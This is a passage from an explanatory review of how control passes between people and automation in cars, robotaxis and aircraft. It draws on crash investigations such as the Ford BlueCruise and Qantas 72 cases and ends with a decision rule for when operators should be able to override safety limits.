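A driver who is watching the road might get seven seconds, while one absorbed in a film might get twelve. The prediction would draw on sensors in the wheel and pedals, cameras that track the driver's gaze, and traffic information. The review describes the cameras as ready for use in one place but lists their validation as still "emerging" in another, where it notes that they predict delays well but work poorly in bad lighting or when their view is obstructed. Wearable heart-rate sensors pick up noise from movement, and a camera that looks for drooping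 eyelids may miss a driver who is fatigued but not sleepy.

An adaptive time budget is most dangerous when the predicted takeover time is too short, because the car then requests the takeover too late. The method depends on a relationship between takeover time, budget and outcome that nobody has yet measured, and Liang and colleagues present their version as a hypothesis to be tested. Until that relationship is measured, it would be prudent to let a prediction lengthen the ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157 but never shorten it.

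Monitoring drivers might be more useful during automated driving than at the handover. If the system detects that a driver has lain down across the seats, it can prompt the driver to sit up without having to predict a takeover time.

#### Staged requests and gradual transfer

A planned takeover, such as one at a motorway exit, leaves time for several signals. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested staged requests that end with a command to take control. Performance improved most among women and among drivers who didn't begin to respond until the command. The second result is promising because a single early request helps drivers who wait until the last moment least. The method doesn't help in an emergency, when there is no time for stages.

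The transfer can also be gradual. Autonomous Vehicle International describes haptic shared control, which researchers at Delft University of Technology studied in a simulator. When the driver takes hold of the wheel, the automation keeps steering but with less force, so the driver can feel which way it is steering and can overpower it. This could reduce the swerving in the first few seconds. However, the driver and the automation both steer for a while, which could leave drivers as unsure of the automation's role as some participants were in the ferry trials.

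#### Showing what the machine sees and does

Drivers sometimes take over when they don't need to, because they can't tell whether the car has noticed a cyclist. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026), a study of driving in complex urban settings, reports that when cars shared their awareness of the situation with drivers, the drivers switched off the automation less often and were no slower to respond to takeover requests. This result is useful because each needless override puts a person who may not be ready in charge of the car.

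There is less evidence on displays that show an active safety limit. The arrows in the racing study show a correction only while it is happening. Both filters had them, so the experiment can't show whether they helped, and Oh and colleagues caution that such cues may change people's driving in unintended ways. They suggest adding cues that coach the driver before the filter has to act. For the F-16's altitude floor, that might be a line on the display that the pilot can see getting closer. This would at least let an operator learn where the limit is without reaching it, though the ferry trials suggest that the display has to be brief.

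#### Training

*A behavioral inoculation method to improve critical takeover performance* (2025) tries to correct drivers' mistaken ideas about takeovers by having them practise and showing them the consequences of unsafe behaviour. This addresses Bainbridge's point about practice. But unlike pilots, who return to the simulator regularly, car owners might train only once, when they collect the car, and need that training three years later. Trials of such training should therefore retest people after a long gap.

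### What simulators leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, where nobody can get hurt and participants know that a takeover request is coming. In the Department for Transport study, participants had eight requests in one session, each after no more than four minutes of automated driving, whereas an owner might go for weeks without one. The racing game gave no sensation of motion, so "comfort" meant how smooth the drive looked and felt through the controls.

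These conditions probably make people quicker than they would be on the road, though the artificial setting could also slow some of them down. The short sessions are a bigger problem. A four-minute drive can't test whether people stay attentive beyond Bainbridge's limit of half an hour, or how their skills decay over months or years. Oh and colleagues included the last unassisted session to check whether people had come to rely on the filter, and they warn that longer exposure may hold back drivers' own skills. But ten minutes with a filter is too short to show the effects of using one for a year.

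Studies in real vehicles are rarer. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, worked with experienced driving assessors in a "Wizard-of-Oz" vehicle, in which a person acts as the automation. They asked how to judge a driver's use of automated lane keeping, not how long ordinary drivers take to respond. Driving assessors are also likely to be more attentive than most drivers. A better test of Bainbridge's argument would follow ordinary owners for a year or more and compare their first takeovers with their last.

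## What has happened in systems already in use?

Owners have used hands-free driving on ordinary roads for several years, and no simulator study can reproduce that experience. Ford's BlueCruise is unusually well documented because two fatal crashes in 2024 led federal investigators to publish detailed data on what the cars and their drivers did.

BlueCruise steers and controls the car's speed, and on certain mapped motorways it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. They must keep watching the road and take over whenever the system can't handle a situation. The system allows no set time for the handover, because the driver has to be ready at every moment. A camera on the steering column checks where the driver is looking. If the driver looks away for five seconds, the car alerts them. If they still don't look back, the alerts become more insistent, and then the car brakes.

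### What Ford knew before the launch

The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential Ford research from 2018 and 2019, before the company released BlueCruise in 2021. In the first study, more than 40 people drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise, General Motors' rival system. The first signal to take back control was a flashing green light, which 80% of them missed, though they noticed later warnings. A quarter wrongly believed that the car would steer itself back if it veered out of its lane.

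In 2019 Ford tested its own system on a California highway, and 60% of drivers made the same mistake about the lane. More than half failed to press the correct cruise-control button. When Ford simulated an event that required drivers to take the wheel, 10% didn't respond to the first prompts.

Ford told the Journal that it then refined the dashboard graphics and the wording of the alerts, and that nearly everyone in pre-launch tests understood the critical features after one drive. Ford's response addresses the misunderstandings better than the missed warnings, because a driver can know what a light means and still not notice it.

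### Two crashes without a request to take over

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reported on both fatal crashes in March 2026. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives these details:

| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 75 mph (limit 70) | 72 mph (limit 45, in roadworks) |
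| Obstacle, at night | A car stopped in the centre lane | Two cars stopped in the left lane |
| Deaths | One | Two |
| Alerts to look at the road | 29 s and 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Collision warning | Unknown, because the module recorded nothing | Requested only in the last 0.2 s |
| Driver | Looking mostly at the navigation screen | Drunk, facing forward, probably using a phone |
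| Braking or evasive steering | None | None |

The data show no alert from BlueCruise telling either driver to take over because of the obstacle. The earlier alerts were only about where the drivers were looking. A glance at the road was enough to end an alert, and BlueCruise kept driving.

Earlier in the trip, BlueCruise twice prompted the San Antonio driver to put his hands back on the wheel, and both times he did so within two seconds. But he failed to notice a hazard that the car had not warned him about, and Bainbridge thought people were bad at this kind of monitoring.

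The gaze monitor did little to keep drivers watching the road. Its five-second timer restarted whenever the camera detected a forward glance of 0.2 seconds. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and ahead for 0.2 would watch the road 4% of the time and never get an alert. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked ahead for at most 0.4 seconds by one of the NTSB's counts and about one second by another, yet the system classed him as attentive. In Philadelphia, the driver seems to have held her phone in line with the road, and the system classed her as attentive with high confidence. The NTSB wants Ford to make the monitor add up short distractions and distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road.

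Ford had also designed the cruise control not to brake for stationary vehicles above a certain speed. The NTSB puts this threshold at 65 mph, while *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, puts it at 62 mph. At long range, sensors can mistake a sign or bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard in response endangers the traffic behind. But the owner's manual didn't mention the threshold, so a driver who had seen the car brake for stopped vehicles in slower traffic could reasonably expect it to do the same on a motorway. This is close to mode confusion, except that nothing on the display changes when the car crosses the threshold.

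Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on in both cars. It acts only when its confidence in a detected hazard reaches 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0.

Speed made the Philadelphia crash much harder to avoid. The NTSB estimates that the stopped car was visible from at least 524 feet (160 m) if no traffic blocked the view. Assuming braking at 4 m/s², the time-budget formula gives a driver travelling at the 45 mph limit 5.4 seconds before having to brake, compared with 1.1 seconds at 71 mph. Drivers could use BlueCruise with its speed-limit assistance off, and even with it on, they could set a speed 20 mph above the detected limit. The car's map still had the old limit of 55 mph, so the assistance would have permitted 72 mph unless the camera had read the roadworks signs.

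The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash mainly to the driver's distraction and overreliance on the automation, and named the car's failure to detect the stationary vehicle as a contributing cause. It attributed the Philadelphia crash mainly to alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction and overreliance, with Ford's poor integration of speed control as a contributing cause. Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which concerns the design rather than a broken part.

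### A disputed override in Ohio

In a third crash, it is disputed whether the driver could take control at all. According to The Wall Street Journal, a Ford engineer told the company that her husband had tried to switch off BlueCruise when their F-150 pickup drifted out of its lane, but that the system wouldn't turn off. The truck hit a guardrail and rolled over. Ford says its data show that neither BlueCruise nor the cruise control was active in the last 20 seconds, and that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

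An override failed if the couple are right, but if Ford is right, the driver already had control and pressed the wrong pedal. The data supporting Ford's account came from Ford, so an independent reading of them would carry more weight.

In the remaining type of failure, a car asks the driver to take over and the driver doesn't respond. Clear examples are easier to find in Ford's tests than in the crash investigations. NHTSA identified four other frontal collisions with stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects, two of them involving cars with BlueCruise, but it doesn't say in its summary whether the cars had asked their drivers to take over. NHTSA was still investigating BlueCruise after the NTSB announced its findings, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*.

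### Remote help for driverless cars

When a driverless taxi meets a situation it can't interpret, there is no driver on board to take over, so it sends a question to a person in a control centre. The companies call this remote assistance and distinguish it from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from a distance.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they divide authority between their vehicles and remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, says that Aurora's staff can only advise its driverless trucks, which act on a suggestion "only if and when" they can do so safely. If nobody answers, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. May Mobility replied that its vehicles must validate every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. As the companies describe them, both designs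 treat advice as a request that the vehicle must check before acting, as the drone in an earlier section did with "go right".

Some companies let remote staff do more than give advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, in which Senator Edward J. Markey's office summarises the companies' replies, says that Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. Waymo told the senator that it has never used remote driving, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some of its US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but Waymo says this has happened only in training.

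All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 tested that claim. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus, as US drivers must when one is loading children. Other vehicles then passed the bus, according to School Bus Fleet, and the car asked a remote agent whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No". The NTSB reports that the car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

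The agent's mistake shows a weakness in the claim that the vehicle checks the advice. Write the rule as a guard condition:

car passes bus → ¬(bus signals active)

If a remote agent suggests a path that crosses a kerb, the car can check the path against its own sensor data and reject it. In Austin, however, the guard condition tested a fact that the agent had supplied. The car had requested that fact because its own assessment was uncertain, so it had no firm basis for rejecting the answer. This kind of safeguard is therefore weakest on the questions that vehicles send to people.

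A better rule would depend on how much harm each mistake could do. Waiting unnecessarily behind a bus wastes a minute, but passing one that is loading could kill a child. The car could therefore accept "yes" from one person but require more evidence for "no", such as a second agent's answer or a clear view of retracted stop arms.

Markey asks in his report whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether delayed video was to blame. The NTSB places this agent in Michigan, but both questions are fair to ask about Waymo's overseas staff, who make up half of its remote workforce and need only a local licence. Waymo gives the average one-way delay as 150 milliseconds for US staff and 250 for overseas staff. That difference matters little when a car is stopped and waiting for an answer, but delay matters more in remote driving. Researchers cited in the report consider a delay of 300 milliseconds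 potentially dangerous for remote driving, and a car at Tesla's 10 mph limit moves 1.3 m in that time. Tesla gave no figure for its delay.

The Austin case is also distinct from Waymo's other school bus incidents. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes before Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo said a software fault had contributed to such incidents, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Those earlier passes are not evidence of bad remote advice, but they do suggest that the car's own recognition of school buses could not be relied on to catch a person's mistake.

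Remote staff can also help after something goes wrong. The NTSB says that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

Every company refused to tell Markey how often its remote staff intervene. May Mobility argued that the numbers aren't comparable between companies and could mislead. That concern supports agreeing on a definition, but it is a weak reason to publish nothing. Markey plans legislation on reporting, delays, and the location and qualifications of remote staff. In the House of Representatives, Carter (2026) asked the Transportation Department to investigate the use of remote staff abroad.

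### Cars that let the driver look away

Conditionally automated (Level 3) cars come closest to the handover protocol described earlier. Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes-Benz was the only company to offer Level 3 automation in private cars in the United States. Its Drive Pilot system arrived in late 2023 and worked in motorway traffic jams at up to 40 mph.

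Mercedes paused the system in January 2026. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to rising costs, limited usefulness and changes among suppliers. It also says regulation still restricts where such systems can operate. Mercedes representatives told WardsAuto that the 2026 S-Class would instead get a system the driver must supervise, while engineers work on a later Level 3 version for speeds up to 81 mph.

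That later version's task is harder because UN Regulation 157 implies a warning distance more than twice as long at 81 mph as at 40 mph.

BMW has made a similar move. S&P Global Mobility (2026) refers to the company's "former" Personal Pilot L3. It says BMW's newer supervised system, which allows hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 km/h, costs a fraction as much. S&P expects supervised systems to spread much faster than Level 3 until 2030.

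The reported reasons are mostly commercial, so the withdrawals are little evidence of whether drivers took over safely. They may still make handovers worse. A Level 3 car has to give its driver time to return to the task, which adds the cost of sensors and backup systems. A supervised car can leave the driver to notice a stopped vehicle, as BlueCruise did, and more people will buy it because it is cheaper.

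### What the records leave out

Ford says that drivers have travelled more than half a billion miles with its technology. It also told The Wall Street Journal that, of about 2,000 reports to NHTSA, roughly three dozen involved crashes and nine of those involved hands-free BlueCruise. These figures give only a very weak estimate of the crash rate, one per 56 million miles, because the nine are only reported crashes and the two figures may cover different periods. Hands-free driving is also limited to motorways with visible lane markings, where crashes are rarer than on other roads. A fair comparison would need data on manual driving on the same roads, at the same times of day and in the same weather.

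Crash counts also depend on how a manufacturer finds out about crashes. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report certain serious crashes if a system like BlueCruise was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Of the 35 reports Ford filed up to December 2025, only two list the car's own data link as the source, and in one of those the driver had told Ford. A company whose cars automatically notified it of every airbag deployment would appear to have more crashes, even if its system were safer.

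The 30-second window can also include crashes that happened after a successful handover, such as when a driver switches off the automation and hits a guardrail 20 seconds later. For most cases, only recorded data can distinguish these from crashes in which the driver never looked up, and no federal rule requires cars to record what a partial automation system was doing. In Philadelphia, the module that logs nearby vehicles kept only two seconds of data from before the impact, so the NTSB couldn't establish when the car ahead had swerved away.

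The largest omission from the crash records is successful handovers. Suppose nine crashes followed a failure to take over. The failure rate is 9% if drivers took over successfully 90 other times and 0.1% if they did so 9,000 times, but the records are identical in both cases. NHTSA's file of 2,004 non-crash reports contains some of these successes, such as when drivers had to brake hard because the cruise control didn't slow the car, but people rarely write to a regulator about a crash they avoided.

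The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require cars to record alerts, faults and whether the automation was engaged. If cars save these data only after a crash, the successes will remain uncounted. One of Ford's data programmes already collects some of the necessary data, logging alerts and mode changes every second while participating cars are on mapped motorways. That log recorded the San Antonio driver's two prompt responses, but investigators looked at them only because he later crashed.

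## When should a person be able to overrule the safety limit?

The drivers in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes would have been safer if their cars had braked automatically. The opposite failure, which is rarer, occurs when a machine enforces a wrong safety limit and the person at the controls can't override it. A limit can be wrong because false data trigger it when there is no danger, or because its designer did not foresee an emergency in which breaking it is safer.

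### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011), traces the cause to the computers that limit the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. If this angle gets too large, the wing loses lift, or stalls. The computers prevent this by lowering the nose, whatever the pilot does with the sidestick.

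Three units supplied the angle. The computers averaged the first two and used the third as a check. If either of the first two differed too much from the middle value of the three, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next reading without checking it against the others. A false spike could therefore be accepted if it came 1.2 seconds after another. On this flight, unit 1 gave 50.6° when the true angle was 2.3°, so the average was 26°.

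| Time (UTC) | Angle of attack that the computers used | What the pilots could do |
|---|---|---|
| 04:40:26 | Roughly the true angle, as the computers filtered out the first spikes | Fly by hand, after the autopilot disconnected |
| 04:42:27 | 26° | Nothing to raise the nose for about 1.8 s |
| Next two and a half minutes | Roughly the true angle | Fly by hand |
| 04:45:08 | Falsely high again | Nothing to raise the nose for about 2.8 s |
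| Afterwards | No further false value that moved the aircraft | Fly by hand, with the stall protection off |

The captain pulled back at once both times. In the first drop the aircraft lost 690 feet, and almost everyone not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

A more extreme false reading would have done less harm. The computers switch off one of the two functions that lowered the nose if the angle they are using exceeds 30°. A false reading of 60° would have raised the average to 31°, switching off that function and removing four of the ten degrees by which the elevators moved. Plausible false values are therefore more dangerous than absurd ones, which range checks catch.

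An override button probably would not have helped the captain, because 1.8 seconds is hardly long enough to find one. The pilots lacked knowledge more than authority. They could already have prevented the drop by switching off the air-data part of unit 1, and they had two minutes to do it, but they saw no message with that instruction and no sign that the fault could affect the flight controls. By the time the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, Airbus had issued a procedure, and the crew switched the unit off after 28 seconds.

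### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of the 737 MAX had more authority, but two of the aircraft still crashed. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board (Bellamy, 2019). A second MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346. In both accidents, a function called MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have. Boeing added MCAS to improve how the aircraft handles at high angles of attack, so it is not strictly a limit, but it raises the same question because it moved the horizontal tail against the pilots' commands.

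The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS used only one of them on any flight. The Indonesian investigator's report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), sets out what the pilots' controls could do about it:

| Pilot's action | Effect on MCAS |
|---|---|
| Pull the control column back | None. Pulling normally stops the tail from moving the nose down, but Boeing disabled this while MCAS was active |
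| Press the electric trim switches | Stops or reverses the movement, but MCAS can start again after five seconds if the reading is still high |
| Move a cutout switch | Cuts power to the motor that moves the tail, leaving the pilots a hand wheel |

The five-second reset relied on the assumption that pilots would trim the aircraft all the way back to neutral. If they trim back only partway, limiting each activation does not limit the total movement. For example, if each activation moves the tail two units and the pilot reverses only one, the tail is five units from neutral after five rounds.

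Using a cutout switch would have ended the cycle, but the pilots first had to work out what was happening, and KNKT found that nobody had told them about MCAS. A warning that the two sensors disagreed might have helped, although its checklist contained no actions for the crew. Because of a software error, the warning worked only with an optional display, which about 20% of airlines had bought but Lion Air had not. Boeing found the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020.

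Boeing's analysis also assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, in line with official US guidance. The Lion Air crew took longer, and investigators found that the assumptions about pilots' responses were "incorrect", according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. An override adds little to a safety argument without evidence that people will recognise when to use it.

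### An emergency outside the limit

Even with perfect sensors, a limit can block the right action. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine, rolled and fell into a near-vertical dive off California. The pilot pulled out at an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice the load the aircraft was designed for. The force damaged the tail, but the crew regained control at about 10,000 feet (3 km).

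A rough calculation shows what a limit would have cost. For an aircraft that pulls out of a vertical dive at constant speed v and load factor n, the height lost is:

(v²/g) × ln(n/(n − 1))

At 250 m/s, the aircraft would need 3.3 km of height with a 2.5 g limit and 1.3 km at a steady 5.5 g. The limit adds 2 km, or nearly 3 km at 300 m/s, which is about all the height the crew had left. The real difference would have been smaller if the 5.5 g lasted only a moment.

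Airbus replied that its A320 would never have entered the dive, because its computers would have kept it level. That is a good answer for this accident, which began when the crew mishandled the loss of an engine, but it doesn't cover an emergency that begins with damage or a fault the computers can't correct.

### The case for the limit

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on US fighters is the best evidence that a machine should sometimes act against its operator, or without one. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain and warns the pilot of a coming collision. If the pilot doesn't respond, it pulls the aircraft up at the last moment, then returns control once the path is safe.

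In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* gives a higher count: 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The laboratory also says that controlled flight into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98% of those cases. If so, it could prevent nearly three quarters of F-16 fatalities, though the 98% is the developer's own estimate.

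Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights, with no failures. If those pull-ups were independent and typical of real ones, the failure rate is very probably below 0.2%. The count of saves does not measure how often the system pulled up unnecessarily.

Two of the rescued pilots needed the limit for different reasons. One, a trainee, lost consciousness under high g in an F-16 (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). The other became disoriented while flying an F-22 on instruments over Alaska in June 2020 (Popular Science, *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*).

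A disoriented pilot might override the safety limit because they feel certain that the aircraft is climbing when it is diving. That risk is a reason to make the limit absolute. The risk of a pilot losing consciousness is not, because an unconscious pilot can't operate an override.

Auto GCAS needs no action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog. Its record is therefore evidence for a limit that acts unless somebody stops it, but provides little evidence about whether a limit that nobody can stop would save more people. Overriding such a limit should take more than moving the stick, because an unconscious pilot may be slumped against the stick and a disoriented one may already be pushing it the wrong way.

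### Limits that yield to force

Airliner manufacturers disagree about whether pilots should be able to exceed safety limits. In normal operation, flight-envelope protection on the Airbus A320 and its successors prevents pilots from exceeding limits on quantities such as angle of attack and load, although pilots can switch to control rules with fewer protections. On the Boeing 777, the controls become harder to move as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot can exceed it by applying enough force.

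The argument for the firm limit is that it lets pilots use the aircraft's full performance. To avoid a collision, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once, without having to judge how close the aircraft is to its limits. When an A320 lost both engines and landed on the Hudson River in 2009, the limit let the captain pull fully back without risk of a stall, according to the NTSB. It also kept the aircraft slightly below its largest possible angle of attack.

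The 1985 dive is the main evidence for a limit that yields to force. The crash of American Airlines Flight 587 in 2001, in which the pilot's rudder inputs broke the tail fin off an Airbus A300, is evidence against one. A firm limit on the rudder could have prevented this, but one that yields to force might not have, because pilots also push hard when they are startled and haven't thought about what they are doing.

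Each side relies on a few accidents and an argument about what would have happened otherwise. A proper test would compare accident rates in aircraft that differ only in whether the pilot can overrule the safety limit, and no such aircraft exist.

### A rule for deciding

The choice depends on how likely the limit is to be wrong and what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the limit is wrong, given that the operator insists on breaking it. Let L_b be the loss from wrongly blocking the operator, and L_p the loss from wrongly permitting the command. Blocking has an expected loss of p·L_b, and permitting has one of (1 − p)·L_p. The system should allow the override when:

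p·L_b > (1 − p)·L_p, or equivalently p > L_p/(L_p + L_b)

If wrongly permitting an override would do as much harm as wrongly blocking it, the override is worth allowing once the limit is more likely wrong than right. This was roughly the case in the 1985 dive, where breaking up and hitting the sea would both have killed everyone. If wrongly permitting the override would do ten times as much harm, the probability that the limit is wrong must exceed 10/11, or about 0.91. For Auto GCAS, the ratio of harms is far higher in most peacetime flying, because a needless pull-up spoils a manoeuvre while a missed one kills the pilot.

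The share of interventions that are wrong, p, is hard to estimate because it depends on how often the limit acts correctly as well as how often it acts wrongly. The ATSB counted one accident from this fault in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, which is within the rate that certification rules allow for a failure of that severity. If the limit acts correctly once in 100,000 hours, there were about 280 correct interventions in that time, and 0.4% of the total were wrong. If it acts correctly once in ten million hours, there were about three correct interventions, and a quarter of the total were wrong.

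The operator's insistence is also evidence, and its value depends on the operator's state. Suppose that operators insist in 90% of cases in which the limit is wrong. The other figures here are equally invented:

| Situation | Chance that the limit is wrong, before anyone insists | Operators who insist when the limit is right | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors agree | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.002 |
| Sensors disagree | 1 in 2 | 5% | 0.95 |
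| Sensors disagree and the operator is confused | 1 in 2 | 30% | 0.75 |

With a threshold of 0.91, only the second case justifies an override. In the first, operators rarely insist wrongly, but the limit is wrong far more rarely, so almost everyone who insists is mistaken. In the third, the fault that makes the limit doubtful has also confused the operator. This can happen, because the Qantas crew received false stall and overspeed warnings from the same unit that sent the computers false data. Their captain relied on the standby instruments and the other pilot's display. An operator's insistence deserves more weight when it rests on information that the limit doesn't use.

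Designers cannot work out p during each emergency. The best they can do is identify conditions in which p is likely to be high, such as a disagreement between sensors, and allow the override only then.

### Between absolute and optional

Designs between the two extremes change what there is to prove. Here "beyond" means beyond the limit:

| Design | Main property to prove |
|---|---|
| Absolute limit | G ¬beyond |
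| Deliberate extra action, such as holding a switch | G (beyond → switch held) |
| Consent of a second person | G (beyond → both consent) |
| Partial authority for the automation | G (automation's effect ≤ what the operator can counteract) |
| Automatic withdrawal when sensors disagree | G (sensors agree → ¬beyond) |

The first property assumes correct sensor data. On Qantas Flight 72, the computers enforced it using false angle-of-attack data.

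Requiring an extra action to override the limit prevents accidental and reflex overrides, but it takes time and doesn't stop an operator who is confident and wrong. A switch that must be held down has an advantage over one that latches, because the limit returns when the operator lets go.

Requiring a second person to agree to the override helps only a little. If each person wrongly insists 5% of the time and they judge independently, both wrongly insist 0.25% of the time. In the table's first case, where the sensors agree, this raises p from 0.002 to about 0.03. Two people looking at the same false display also aren't judging independently. Requiring a second person's consent suits slow decisions, such as authorising the suspension of a safeguard in a chemical plant, but is useless in an emergency that lasts two seconds.

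#### Limiting the limit

Boeing's redesign of MCAS limits the automation's authority. According to a company statement in Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*, MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. The second change keeps repeated movements from accumulating, and the third lets pilots resist MCAS without first diagnosing the fault.

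The property for partial authority is attractive because it can hold for any sensor reading, just as the proof for the robot's gate holds for any operator. However, automation with partial authority can't guarantee that it will prevent the condition it guards against, because a pilot who pulls hard enough can overcome it.

The A330 already had a weaker limit below 500 feet, where a false pitch-down would be most dangerous. There, the stall protection acted only after the angle of attack had been too high for two seconds. The computers rejected any unit whose reading was wrong for more than one second, so spikes from a single unit could not trigger the protection. The delay also makes the protection respond later to a real stall.

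#### Withdrawing the limit

The system can withdraw a safety limit automatically, without a decision from the operator. If it has only two sensors and they disagree, it can't tell which is wrong, so it has to withdraw the limit. With three, it can reject the reading that differs from the other two and keep the limit. This fails if two sensors are wrong in the same way, because the system then rejects the correct reading. Airbus had judged that case extremely improbable for the A330.

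On Qantas 72 a limit stayed active on false data, but withdrawing a limit can also leave people unprotected when they most need help. In June 2009 Air France Flight 447, another A330, was crossing the Atlantic when ice probably blocked its speed sensors. The measured speeds disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the stall protection shut off, as designed. The confused crew then stalled the aircraft, did not recognise the stall and never recovered, and everyone on board died.

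A designer who chooses withdrawal therefore has a second property to prove:

G (limit withdrawn → F≤T operator informed)

The A330's computers could reject a unit's data for the rest of a flight without displaying a message. Even a clear message in the cockpit doesn't prove that anybody understood it.

The property in the table is also impossible to satisfy if the sensors start to agree again while the aircraft is stalled, because no controller can end a stall instantly. The designer has to allow time for recovery by requiring only that the aircraft be within the limit once the sensors have agreed for, say, ten seconds. The fault on Qantas 72 also involved a return to normal operation, at the end of the 1.2-second hold, and the ATSB recommends examining such transitions with particular care.

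These designs work best in combination. Suppose the inspection robot's two distance sensors disagree about whether its arm is 10 cm from a drum, and the operator can see on camera that there is plenty of room. At full speed, a mistake could puncture the drum, which would be ten times as bad as delaying the inspection, so p would have to exceed 0.91. If the override works only while the operator holds a switch, and only at creep speed with little force, the worst result might be a dent, which would be half as bad as the delay. The threshold then falls to one third, which a camera view could reasonably meet.
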